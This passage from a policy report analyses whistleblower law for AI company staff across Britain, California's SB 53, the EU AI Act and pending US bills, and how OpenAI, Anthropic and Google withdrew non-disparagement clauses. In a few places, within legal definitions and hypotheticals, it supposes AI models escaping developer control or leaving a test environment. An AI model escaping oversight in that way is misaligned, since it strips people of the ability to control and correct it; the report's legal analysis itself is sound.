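British law covers a wider list of subjects. Under the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, a disclosure can qualify for protection if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and that it tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, a danger to someone's health or safety, damage to the environment, or the deliberate concealment of any of these. Parliament added sexual harassment to the list from April 2026.

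In Britain, a disclosure about a danger to health or safety can be protected even when the employer is not breaking the law. If Ruth worked in London and her test showed that a model could help someone shut down a hospital's computers, she could make a protected disclosure about it even if the company could legally release the model.

The Act also covers dangers that are "likely" to arise in future, but it is hard to say how this applies to AI. In a case about a legal obligation, a British appeal tribunal held that "likely" means more probable than not. Many people who worry about advanced AI think a catastrophe is possible but improbable. They could argue that exposing someone to a serious risk already endangers them, as a driver who speeds past a school endangers children even though he probably won't hit one. That seems the better reading of "endangered", but a researcher who relied on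 it could not be sure a tribunal would agree.

Section 43J of *Part IVA Protected disclosures* (2024) makes a contract term void "in so far as" it would stop a worker from making such a disclosure. This protection applies to settlement agreements as well as employment contracts, and the worker can't waive it. Google DeepMind's clause therefore could not prevent Kirsch's disclosure.

Because of the words "in so far as", section 43J removes only the part of the clause that blocks protected disclosures. A disclosure has to convey information, so Ruth's opinion that the published safety policy is too weak would probably not qualify. Liguori's objection to working with the military would probably not qualify either, unless she could point to facts that showed a crime, a danger or one of the other listed failures. A court might refuse to enforce a lifelong ban on such opinions, but for reasons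 other than section 43J.

### Going to the press in Britain

British law sets stricter conditions for protection as the audience gets wider. A worker who tells her employer needs only the reasonable beliefs described above. If she goes to an official regulator, she must also reasonably believe that the matter falls within its remit and that what she says is substantially true.

Section 43G adds conditions for disclosures to a newspaper. She must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, and she must not be acting for personal gain, so selling the story would usually disqualify her. She also needs one of three reasons for going beyond the employer or a regulator: she has already told one of them substantially the same thing, she reasonably expects the employer to punish her if she tells either, or there is no suitable regulator and she reasonably expects the employer to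 hide or destroy the evidence.

Finally, going to the newspaper must be reasonable in all the circumstances. A tribunal will consider how serious the problem is, whether it is continuing, and what the employer did about any earlier report. Under section 43H, a worker reporting an "exceptionally serious" failure does not need any of the three reasons, but the other conditions still apply.

Suppose Ruth reports her 14 failures to the company in May and the company does nothing. In July she learns that it will release the model within a week, and she gives a newspaper a short description of the problem without the technical details. She has a fairly good case for legal protection. If she goes to the newspaper first and hands over everything she has, her case is much weaker, even though the danger is the same.

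These rules are a reasonable compromise, because they give a company the chance to fix the problem and let a worker take it elsewhere if the company refuses. But Ruth has to judge in advance whether the rules will protect her, and a tribunal will judge the same question later with more time and information. The test of what is "reasonable in all the circumstances" is unlikely to reassure her if she is frightened, and she may decide to say nothing or to speak anonymously.

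### Britain's new limits on NDAs

The Employment Rights Act 2025, which became law on 18 December 2025 according to Stone King, will void any contract term that stops a worker from disclosing harassment or discrimination, or how the employer responded to it. Clifford Chance's *Restrictions on non-disclosure agreements* (2026) explains that this will include non-disparagement clauses. The change should take effect in 2027.

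A worker who wants confidentiality will still be able to choose it in an "excepted agreement". The government proposed in April 2026 that she should first get independent written advice and then state in writing that she wants the agreement. She would have 14 days after signing to change her mind, and could still talk to certain people, including the police, lawyers, doctors and close family. The agreement could cover only incidents that had already happened, so an employer could not put this kind of confidentiality term in a new recruit's contract.

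These would have been good rules for the exit agreements at AI companies. Someone who signed OpenAI's papers on the last day of a seven-day deadline could have spent the next two weeks finding a lawyer and still withdrawn. Nanda, who later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak, might have been asked whether he wanted the secrecy.

But the Act does not cover AI safety. It applies to harassment and discrimination, and the government has not extended it to dangerous products or broken promises. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) also confirms that existing agreements will keep their old terms, so Google DeepMind's staff will gain no protection from the Act under contracts they have already signed, even for harassment.

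### A lawful danger, told to the public

Suppose an AI company releases Ruth's model after nine days of testing. No law requires longer testing, and the company has made no promise to investors or customers about how long it tests. Ruth thinks the model is dangerous and wants to tell a newspaper what she found, but most of the general rules would not protect her.

| Rule | Subject | Recipient | Does it cover Ruth's warning? |
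|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17(a) | Possible securities violations | The SEC | No |
| Trade-secret immunity | Suspected violations of law | US officials, a lawyer, or a court under seal | No |
| *McLaren Macomb* | Pay and working conditions | Colleagues, agencies, the press and others | Only if it is part of a labour dispute |
| California Government Code, section 12964.5 | Unlawful acts in the workplace | Anyone | No |
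| Employment Rights Act 1996 | Seven kinds of failure, including danger to health or safety | The employer or a regulator; the press on stricter conditions | Possibly |
| Employment Rights Act 2025, from 2027 | Harassment and discrimination | Anyone, unless there is an excepted agreement | No |

Legislators had reasons to draw the line here. A court can decide whether Ruth had grounds to suspect a crime, but it is poorly equipped to judge whether nine days of testing was enough. If an employee's own view of the danger were sufficient, anyone who lost an argument about it at work could publish the company's secrets. Going to a regulator first also does less damage if the employee is wrong, because the regulator can investigate without making the secret public.

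These reasons are weaker in an industry with few rules. In aviation, an engineer who finds a serious danger has often found a violation too, because regulators have spent decades writing safety rules. AI developers are still working out how to test their models, and legislators are some way behind them. A researcher may therefore discover a danger years before anyone makes it illegal, and a warning would be most useful during those years.

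British law protects warnings about dangers that break no law, without protecting every disagreement. The person giving the warning must have a reasonable belief in it and, usually, must have tried to raise the matter elsewhere before going to the press. An American state could adopt this approach, since it doesn't depend on special features of British law. Researchers would still be unsure whether they could safely warn about severe but improbable dangers, which are the ones that worry many AI safety researchers most.

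The American rules also give companies a reason to promise less. If a company tells investors that it tests every model for three months and then tests one for nine days, Ruth may have a securities violation to report. She probably has none if the company said only that it takes safety seriously.

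## Whistleblower laws written for AI companies

Several legislatures have tried to protect AI staff who warn about dangers that general law does not cover. By early December 2026, California and the European Union had rules in force, while the US federal bills were still pending. These rules and bills differ on whom they protect, which dangers count and whom a worker may tell. None was written mainly to deal with non-disclosure agreements that hide their own existence.

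### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law applies to developers of "frontier models", which Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish and follow a safety framework.

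These duties help whistleblowers indirectly. California already protected any employee who reported a breach of the law to a government agency, and SB 53 made more of what AI companies might do illegal. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls this the law's major success. Staff can now report a developer that conceals a critical safety incident, or a large developer that ignores its framework or misleads people about it. If Ruth's company promised three months of testing in its framework and then tested for nine days, she can report that without having to find an investor whom the company misled.

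SB 53 also protects some warnings about dangers that break no law, but only when they come from "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A covered employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to investigate. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a "catastrophic risk".

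That term applies only when a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

Ruth's job as a tester would make her a covered employee, but her test result may not qualify. The model she tested gave people usable help with a cyberattack, while the definition covers attacks that a model carries out largely by itself. If a criminal used the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the criminal would be overseeing it, so Ruth might have no protection under this part of the law even if hundreds of people could die. The same kind of help with a nerve agent would probably qualify.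 Ruth would do better to look for a promise in the company's framework that the company has broken.

SB 53 bars developers from making or enforcing contracts that stop covered employees from making these reports. If a company punishes an employee and she sues, she must show that her report contributed to the decision to punish her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A court can order the company to stop, and to pay her legal fees if she wins. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report problems internally. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with providing a secure channel and making employers post notices of workers' rights.

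The law doesn't specify whether someone who has left still counts as an employee. Ruth could argue that she was a covered employee when she signed her exit agreement, so the company had no right to include a term blocking these reports. But if she went to the Attorney General six months later, she would be relying on a court to accept that argument.

### How SB 53 became narrower

Earlier versions of the bill protected more people. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed an early version, the California Assembly analysed one from mid-2025, and another California Legislature analysis covers a later draft.

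| Version | Whom it protected |
|---|---|
| Early Senate version | Employees who reported a "critical risk" or misstatements about how the company managed one |
| Mid-2025 Assembly version | Employees and contractors of large developers who reported risks or noncompliance |
| Later version | Employees of frontier developers who reported certain risks or noncompliance |
| Final law | For dangers, only employees responsible for critical safety incidents |

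Winshell (2025) investigated the changes for the San Francisco Public Press in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Opponents had objected strongly to the early protections in letters to the legislature. Shortly after the transparency bill passed, its author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he could not remember the details of the late amendments. When the newspaper asked who had been involved, a spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions."

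Any employee can still report a breach of the law to an agency, so "illusion" is too strong a word. But an engineer who trains models and sees one behave dangerously may have no protection if testing is somebody else's job. A consultant, as Nanda was at Anthropic, would not be protected either. The company also writes the job descriptions, so it has some influence over who counts as responsible for safety.

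The narrow rule is defensible because safety staff are the most likely to recognise a real danger, but other employees may see it first. An engineer who runs the company's servers, for example, might notice before the safety team does that a model has left its test environment.

### The EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force a few days earlier, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028. It did not postpone Article 87, but staff have fewer possible breaches to report until the high-risk duties apply.

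Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public safety. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later. A company that knows about a danger and does too little to reduce it may therefore be breaking the law in Europe, even if the danger would be lawful in California. The Directive also covers conduct that technically complies with the rules but defeats their purpose.

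The Directive protects former employees, contractors, job applicants and shareholders as well as current staff. Ruth would need reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and concerned a breach. She could report first to her employer, a national authority or the EU's AI Office, which has run an online reporting tool since November 2025.

She could go to a newspaper if she had reported the problem to an authority and it had not taken appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She would not have to wait if she reasonably believed that the danger to the public was imminent or obvious, or that the authority was unlikely to deal with the problem. If she learned that the company would release a dangerous model the following week, she would have a good case for going straight to the press.

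A contract cannot take these rights away. Ruth would not be liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. If the company then punished her, it would have to prove it had other reasons. Her compensation would depend on national law, because each of the 27 member states has its own version of the Directive.

The main limitation for AI staff is that most of the leading developers' employees work in the United States. An American court would probably decide a dispute over Ruth's contract under American law, even if she had reported to the AI Office. Google DeepMind's staff in London depend mainly on British law.

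### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, and it defines AI so broadly that it could protect both a tester at OpenAI and a hospital analyst who worries about a diagnostic system.

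A worker may report three things:

- a breach of federal law connected with AI
- a security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system
- a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security

Ruth's 14 failures could come under the third if the company knew about them and planned to release the model anyway. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that workers would have to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. The bill requires slightly more, because a worker's belief has to be reasonable as well as honest.

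The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out that courts applying this standard have not required the danger to be catastrophic. They think the standard suits AI better than SB 53's threshold, and they are clearly right in the case of Ruth's cyberattack.

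The standard might not help a researcher who thinks there is a 2% chance that a model due in three years will escape human control. Courts applying it to federal employees have considered how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. The harm here would be enormous, but a judge could find the danger too remote.

Grassley's bill protects reports to federal regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, and managers who could deal with the problem. It borrows its standard for danger from the federal employees' whistleblower law, but it doesn't protect disclosures to the press, which that law sometimes protects. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter that his agency was removing marshals from overnight flights to save money.

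A report to Congress could still become public. Ruth could choose any of the 535 members, and the Constitution protects them from lawsuits over what they say in debate. A sympathetic senator could read her findings aloud on the Senate floor.

### What S. 1792 would do about contracts

Senator Chuck Grassley has said that AI companies' restrictive severance agreements and NDAs discourage people from warning the government, according to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. His bill would prevent any contract from waiving or altering the rights it creates, and would bar companies from forcing a worker into arbitration before she can use the bill's remedies.

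This would remove much of the legal risk of making a protected report, but people might still be afraid to make one. The bill makes a waiver ineffective without making it an offence to write one, so a company could leave an overbroad clause in its exit agreement, and the clause would still deter people who don't know the law. SB 53 is stricter because it forbids developers to make such contracts with covered employees. The SEC has also imposed fines under its rule for contract wording alone.

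The bill also would not have helped Kokotajlo when he risked losing his equity. It protects people from punishment for making a report, but OpenAI threatened him for refusing to sign a contract. If Ruth reported a danger to Congress and the company then cancelled her vested equity or barred her from a tender offer, she would have a much better claim, because the bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" as well as employment.

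She would first complain to the Department of Labor. If it had not made a final decision within 180 days, she could sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. As under SB 53, she would have to show that her report contributed to the punishment, and the company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

This rule matters because companies usually give another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Under the bill, she would first have to persuade a court that her concerns were a protected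 report. OpenAI would then need strong evidence for its explanation.

A worker who won would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs. If the company fired Ruth from a job that paid $20,000 a month and she was out of work for ten months, it would owe her $400,000 instead of $200,000. If she had already resigned before making the report, doubled pay would be worth little to her, and she would depend on the court's power to order "any other appropriate remedy", such as restoring her equity.

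A worker would also have to act quickly. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for filing a claim, but that limit applies to lawsuits, and she must first complain to the Department of Labor. The bill uses the complaint procedure for airline whistleblowers, which normally allows 90 days. A worker who waited a year because her contract frightened her could be too late.

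Unlike the SEC's programme, the bill offers no reward for reporting. Legal 500 mentions a possible alternative, the False Claims Act, which lets people sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. That could help an employee whose company lied to a federal agency about a model it was selling, but not one who simply thinks a model is dangerous.

### The attempt to fast-track the bill

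S. 1792 went to the Senate committee that handles labour law, and 22 groups later urged the committee's chairman to support the bill. In late September 2026, shortly before senators left to campaign in the midterm elections, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can stop (see CBS News on another bill, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*). Legal 500 reported on 5 November that S. 1792 was still pending.

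In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But in July a vote to begin debating that bill failed for reasons unrelated to whistleblowers. Democrats objected to its cost and to military action involving Iran, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were still trying to attach AI measures to the year-end defence bill in November, so this route may still have been open.

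If neither attempt succeeds before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the senators will have to reintroduce the bill. Democrats will then control both chambers. Three of the bill's six original backers are Democrats, so the change of control won't necessarily hurt it. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the timing of any AI law uncertain.

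### Rival federal drafts

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a much larger draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Section 113 is closely modelled on Grassley's bill. It protects the same workers, lets them report to the same people, and has the same remedies and ban on waivers.

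The draft differs from Grassley's bill mainly in limiting an "AI violation" to a breach of federal law. It drops his clauses on serious dangers and security lapses, but it also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the federal employees' law, one of which covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

Ruth could argue that this restores the danger standard. The company would answer that those paragraphs protect only people who work for the government. Her reading is better, because the company's would give the reference almost no effect in a section about private employers, and courts try to avoid that. But a frightened employee should not have to hire a lawyer to find out whether an obscure cross-reference covers her. Congress could fix this by copying Grassley's wording.

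The House draft would also require large developers to hire independent auditors and give them access to records and staff. Section 113 does not list these auditors among the people a worker may safely tell. An employee who answered an auditor's questions honestly might therefore have less protection than one who wrote to a member of Congress. Wang, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, worried that staff would be too afraid to tell auditors the truth, and the draft does little to reduce that fear.

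Other proposals are harder to compare. Trahan and Obernolte later introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill to oversee the most capable models. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version but had not released the text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu's American Leadership in AI Act, introduced in April, would also support AI whistleblowers.

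Anthropic has written its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that it would require developers to protect whistleblowers, test their models and submit to regular outside reviews. The policy framework behind the bill would apply only to companies that develop very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Without the bill's wording, outsiders can't tell whether it would protect former staff or reports of dangers that break no law. These details deserve particular attention because Anthropic would be one of the companies that had to comply.

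### What federal law would do to state protections

The June draft would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that this restriction would last three years. The draft's whistleblower section has no end date. Roll Call also reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

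California's general employment laws would remain in force because the draft exempts state laws of general application. It is less clear whether SB 53's whistleblower rules would, since they apply only to AI developers. A court might let them stand because they regulate how a company treats its staff, not how it builds a model.

SB 53's whistleblower protections could still lose much of their value. Most California employees can report a company under SB 53 only for breaking a duty the law created. If Congress suspended California's rules on safety frameworks, a company that ignored its framework would no longer be breaking those rules, and its staff would have less to report. The draft would create some federal duties, which would make up for part of this loss. But if Congress passed the override without section 113, employees in California would be worse off than they are now.

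The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November outline would replace weaker state laws but keep more protective ones, "to create a federal floor". Anthropic's bill would override some state laws on the same three subjects.

A federal minimum standard would be hard to apply to whistleblower rules because neither Grassley's bill nor SB 53 is stronger in every respect. Grassley's bill covers more people and dangers, but SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and forbids certain contracts. Congress would therefore need to let workers use whichever protection suits them.

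### The same warning under each law

Suppose Ruth has left the company and thinks its latest model poses a grave danger, although no specific rule forbids its release. She also signed a non-disparagement clause that forbids her from revealing it exists. The table covers the proposals whose whistleblower terms are clear enough to compare.

| Law or bill | May she report the danger to a regulator? | May she tell the press about it? | May she tell the public that the agreement exists? |
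|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Only if the danger is catastrophic and she had a safety role; uncertain once she has left | No | No |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive (in force) | Often, because failing to reduce a systemic risk may be a breach | Yes, if an authority fails to act, the danger is imminent, or reporting to an authority is unlikely to work | Only if this is necessary to reveal a breach |
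| S. 1792 (pending) | Yes, if the company has not responded appropriately | No | No |
| Great American AI Act draft, section 113 | Probably, through the reference to federal employees' law | No | No |

"No" means the law gives her no special protection. She might still win a lawsuit for another reason, such as if a court refuses to enforce an unfair contract.

The last column is the weakest. Even the European rules, which let her go to the press in some circumstances, protect her for revealing a breach of the AI Act, and a promise not to criticise a company is not normally such a breach. She could give a regulator a full account of the model's dangers and still be unable to tell the reporter why she won't comment on the company.

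A legislature could fix this while leaving trade secrets protected. It could provide that no contract may stop a person from saying she has promised not to criticise an AI company. Ruth would still have to keep her test results confidential, and might still have to keep her opinions to herself, but she could tell the reporter that she had made such a promise.

### How wide the protection should be

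Sayidali and colleagues make a strong case for protecting warnings about dangers that break no law. Karl Koch, one of the three writers, founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies. The three argue that financial whistleblower law always came too late. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the energy company Enron collapsed, and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. Legislators have already seen how AI companies keep staff quiet, so they don't need to wait for a disaster.

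They give the example of an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in. Before it happened, she might have struggled to name a law that the company was breaking, and they say it is unclear whether current law would have protected her. Federal employees can already report such a danger, and New York's general whistleblower law, unlike those of most states, doesn't require a breach of law. There seems to be little reason to give people who test AI models less protection than federal meat inspectors.

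*More on SB 53*, a critical blog post, argues that the law's whistleblower provisions have "serious side-effects" and that California already had significant general protections. It attributes the popularity of such provisions in AI laws to the culture of the leading companies, which have always thought of their work as potentially catastrophic. That culture may explain why AI staff asked for protection, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to ask. The argument about existing law is stronger, at least when a company breaks the law, but the general protections leave a gap for dangers that are lawful.

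The risk of leaks is a more serious objection. A report about a dangerous model may explain how to make it dangerous, or include a technique that a foreign government would like to steal. This risk depends heavily on who receives the report. The California Legislature exempted covered employees' reports under SB 53 from public-records requests, so competitors and newspapers cannot get them that way. A regulator can still have a breach, but so can the company, which holds the same secrets.

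Grassley's bill is riskier because it protects reports to any member of Congress, and most members have no secure system for handling technical secrets about AI. Congress could reduce this risk by naming a few trained staff to receive detailed reports, while still letting workers tell any member that they had made one.

Employees might also report too much. Suppose a regulator has time to investigate 30 reports a year. If a narrow law produces ten reports, five of them about serious dangers, the regulator can investigate them all. A wider law might produce 100 reports, 15 of them about serious dangers. If the regulator chose 30 of those at random, it would probably investigate about four or five of the serious ones, no more than under the narrow law, after investigating three times as many reports.

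But a competent regulator would not choose reports at random. If serious reports were only twice as likely as the others to get its attention, it would investigate about eight of the 15. A wide law therefore needs a regulator that can recognise serious reports and has enough staff to deal with them, which is a better argument for funding the regulator than for telling people not to report.

Some employees will also misuse the protection. A person who expects to be fired for poor work might report a danger, hoping the company will then be afraid to fire her. The reasonable-belief requirement excludes the weakest reports, and a company with good records can still prove that it fired her for poor work. But it may keep a bad employee longer than it should, and small developers will find the legal costs harder to bear than OpenAI would.

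These drawbacks seem worth accepting for reports to a regulator, since nobody can investigate a warning that an employee was too frightened to give. Press disclosures need stricter conditions, because no one can take back a published secret. The European rule is a sensible one to follow. Employees usually have to go to an authority first, but they don't have to wait for a reply while a dangerous model goes on sale.

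## How companies withdraw the clauses, and how to tell

None of the new AI laws gives Ruth a general right to say that she promised not to criticise her old company. For now she needs the company's permission to say so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each announced that they were dropping such clauses, but some of their changes did not affect people who had already signed.

### Five kinds of withdrawal

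Suppose Ruth signed an exit agreement in March, with a promise not to criticise the company and a clause forbidding her to reveal that promise. In June she reads that the company has "dropped its NDAs". The company may have done any of five things.

| What the company does | Can Ruth criticise it? | Can she say that she signed? | Can the company go back on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the form for new staff | No | No | Yes, in the next version |
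| Says it will not enforce the clause | Probably, at little risk | Only if the statement covers the secrecy too | Often, for anything she says later |
| Waives the clause for her by name | Yes | Only if the waiver covers the secrecy too | Not easily, if the waiver is in writing |
| Permits her to say that the clause exists | No | Yes | Not usefully, once she has told people |
| Amends the contract she signed | Yes, if the amendment deletes the promise | Yes, if it deletes the secrecy | Only with her agreement |

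A company that says it will not enforce a clause is only stating its plans, and Ruth's promise stays in the contract. She still breaks it whenever she criticises the company. Courts give her some protection, because a company generally can't sue people for relying on its assurance that it won't enforce a term. But it can often withdraw that assurance for the future by giving reasonable notice. If Ruth publishes a critical article in July, and a new owner announces two years later that it will enforce every contract, she is probably protected for the first article but not for the next one.

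In a waiver, the company gives up its right to enforce Ruth's promise. In California, a written release from an obligation is valid even if the company receives nothing in return. An amendment is the hardest to dispute, and Ruth can show the signed document to a new employer or a newspaper's lawyer.

Permission to disclose is a separate matter. A company can let Ruth tell the reporter about her promise and still hold her to it.

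### OpenAI in May 2024

OpenAI announced that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and releasing former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It then wrote to former staff, but the wording varied between recipients.

In some emails, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", meaning all of it. In others, it wrote that it was "releasing" the person from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision, and did not mention the other terms. OpenAI told Beth Barnes of METR that it would release her from those two provisions in her general release and did not intend to enforce similar provisions in other documents she had signed.

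The first wording only stated an intention, but it presumably covered the secrecy clause along with everything else. In the second, OpenAI gave up its right to enforce the ban on criticism but left the secrecy in place. The former employee from 2017 had received the second kind of email and asked HR for permission before mentioning the release in public. They said they would have been more hesitant to speak if they had not thought to ask.

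When someone pointed out the other wording, this person agreed that the problem might not affect people who had joined after 2019. The person had no equity and had worked at OpenAI when it was purely a nonprofit, which probably explains why their email was different. OpenAI could have avoided the difficulty by adding a sentence to each email saying that people could talk about the agreement.

Barnes also thought the legal status of the email she received was unclear, because her agreement could be changed only in a document both sides had signed. The doubt is real but fairly small. A company that gives up one of its own rights isn't quite changing the contract, and a court would be reluctant to let OpenAI sue someone who had relied on its own written message. But people who were already nervous about criticising OpenAI might have wanted more than a good chance of winning. OpenAI could have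 sent each of them a one-page amendment to sign.

Piper, the Vox reporter, wrote that people who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get the release email, though everyone she knew of who asked for a release got it. The only later signers she knew of who had missed out were people with mutual clauses. Former staff from the early years who got no email therefore had to hear about the release some other way and ask for it.

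The exception for mutual clauses is harder to defend. OpenAI could not cancel its own obligations under such a clause without the other person's consent, but it could have released that person from theirs. It may have thought it unfair to stay silent about people who were free to attack it. Piper believed the exception applied to Ilya Sutskever and probably to Anthropic's leaders, several of whom had come from OpenAI. Jacob Hilton guessed it covered Anthropic's founders and perhaps a few other senior people. If they were right, the exception covered few people, but they included some of those who knew most about how OpenAI's leaders made decisions.

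### Anthropic in July 2024

Anthropic did three of the five things. It removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements, let everyone who had signed such terms say so, and promised not to enforce the old terms against people who raised safety concerns.

Anthropic's permission to disclose was better than OpenAI's because it applied to everyone at once, without anyone having to ask, and included people whose agreements had forbidden them to mention the promise. Anthropic also said it would keep its own side of any mutual agreements. A former employee with a mutual clause could therefore raise safety concerns about Anthropic, while Anthropic still could not disparage them. OpenAI could have offered its former executives the same terms.

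The promise about enforcement was narrower. Neel Nanda asked whether Anthropic still intended to enforce the agreements on subjects other than safety. He later reported that Anthropic had released him from his whole agreement, but that its position on other people's agreements remained unclear. Someone who wanted to criticise how Anthropic treated its staff, or which governments it sold to, would have had to ask for a release or guess whether the subject counted as safety.

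Anthropic announced this in a comment on LessWrong from a newly created account. Another founder, Jack Clark, had to confirm on Twitter that it was the company's official position. A court would probably treat the comment as a genuine assurance, but former employees who don't read LessWrong could easily have missed it. Anthropic invited people with concerns about their agreements to email its personnel department. OpenAI tried to write to every signer, but Anthropic is not known to have done so.

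### Google in autumn 2026

On 30 October 2026, nine days after Sofia Liguori's BBC interview, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. According to IBTimes UK, a spokesperson announced the change for new recruits on 3 November. Google removed only the part of the clause that applied after employment, so new recruits may still have to promise not to criticise the company while they work there.

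Google did not change existing contracts or say whether it would. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that current staff told the Washington Post that Google should remove the clause from those contracts. Spider's Web explains the legal point behind this demand, which is that an employer's assurance about a clause does not delete it from a signed contract.

The assurance also has a practical weakness. Google gave it to staff on an internal platform, which they can't access after they leave, when they would need to rely on it. An employee could keep a copy, but her confidentiality agreement may forbid her to take internal messages home. Press reports of the assurance would help her in court, but a letter from Google would help more.

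Amending the contracts would be easier. Google needs each employee's agreement to change a contract, but few would object to removing a lifelong ban on their speech, and large employers routinely send out revised terms.

| | OpenAI, May 2024 | Anthropic, July 2024 | Google, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New forms | Removed the clause from standard departure papers | Removed it from standard agreements | Removed the part that applies after employment |
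| Promise not to enforce | For some people, the whole agreement | For safety concerns | For people who leave |
| Waiver for named people | For many, but not those with mutual clauses | For Nanda; others unknown | None known |
| Permission to disclose | On request, in at least one case | For everyone | Apparently not needed |
| Signed amendments | None known | None known | None known |

No company is known to have amended the contracts that people had already signed, although an amendment is the only kind of withdrawal that a company could not later reverse on its own.

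### The "Right to Warn" letter

The open letter of June 2024, titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", asked for more than the end of non-disparagement clauses. Its signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough, a point that The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* put in its headline, because such protection mostly covers illegal conduct and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

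1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will set up an anonymous process through which current and former staff can raise concerns about risks with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, and let staff raise these concerns with the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
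4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most controversial because it would sometimes excuse publishing a company's secrets. The signatories limited it by accepting that staff should use the anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed. A company that wanted to prevent its secrets from being published would therefore have had a reason to build a process people trusted.

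Cointelegraph's *Former OpenAI, Anthropic employees call for ‘right to warn’ on AI risks* listed Anthropic among the signatories' former employers because of Nanda, who by then worked at Google DeepMind. He signed the letter about a month before Anthropic announced that people in his position could talk about their agreements. The letter asked companies to give up a kind of clause that he had apparently signed himself and could not yet mention.

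OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its board's new safety committee. Google declined to comment. Neither company adopted the principles. No leading AI company appears to have adopted all four since, though several have moved towards the first two.

### Anthropic's written promise

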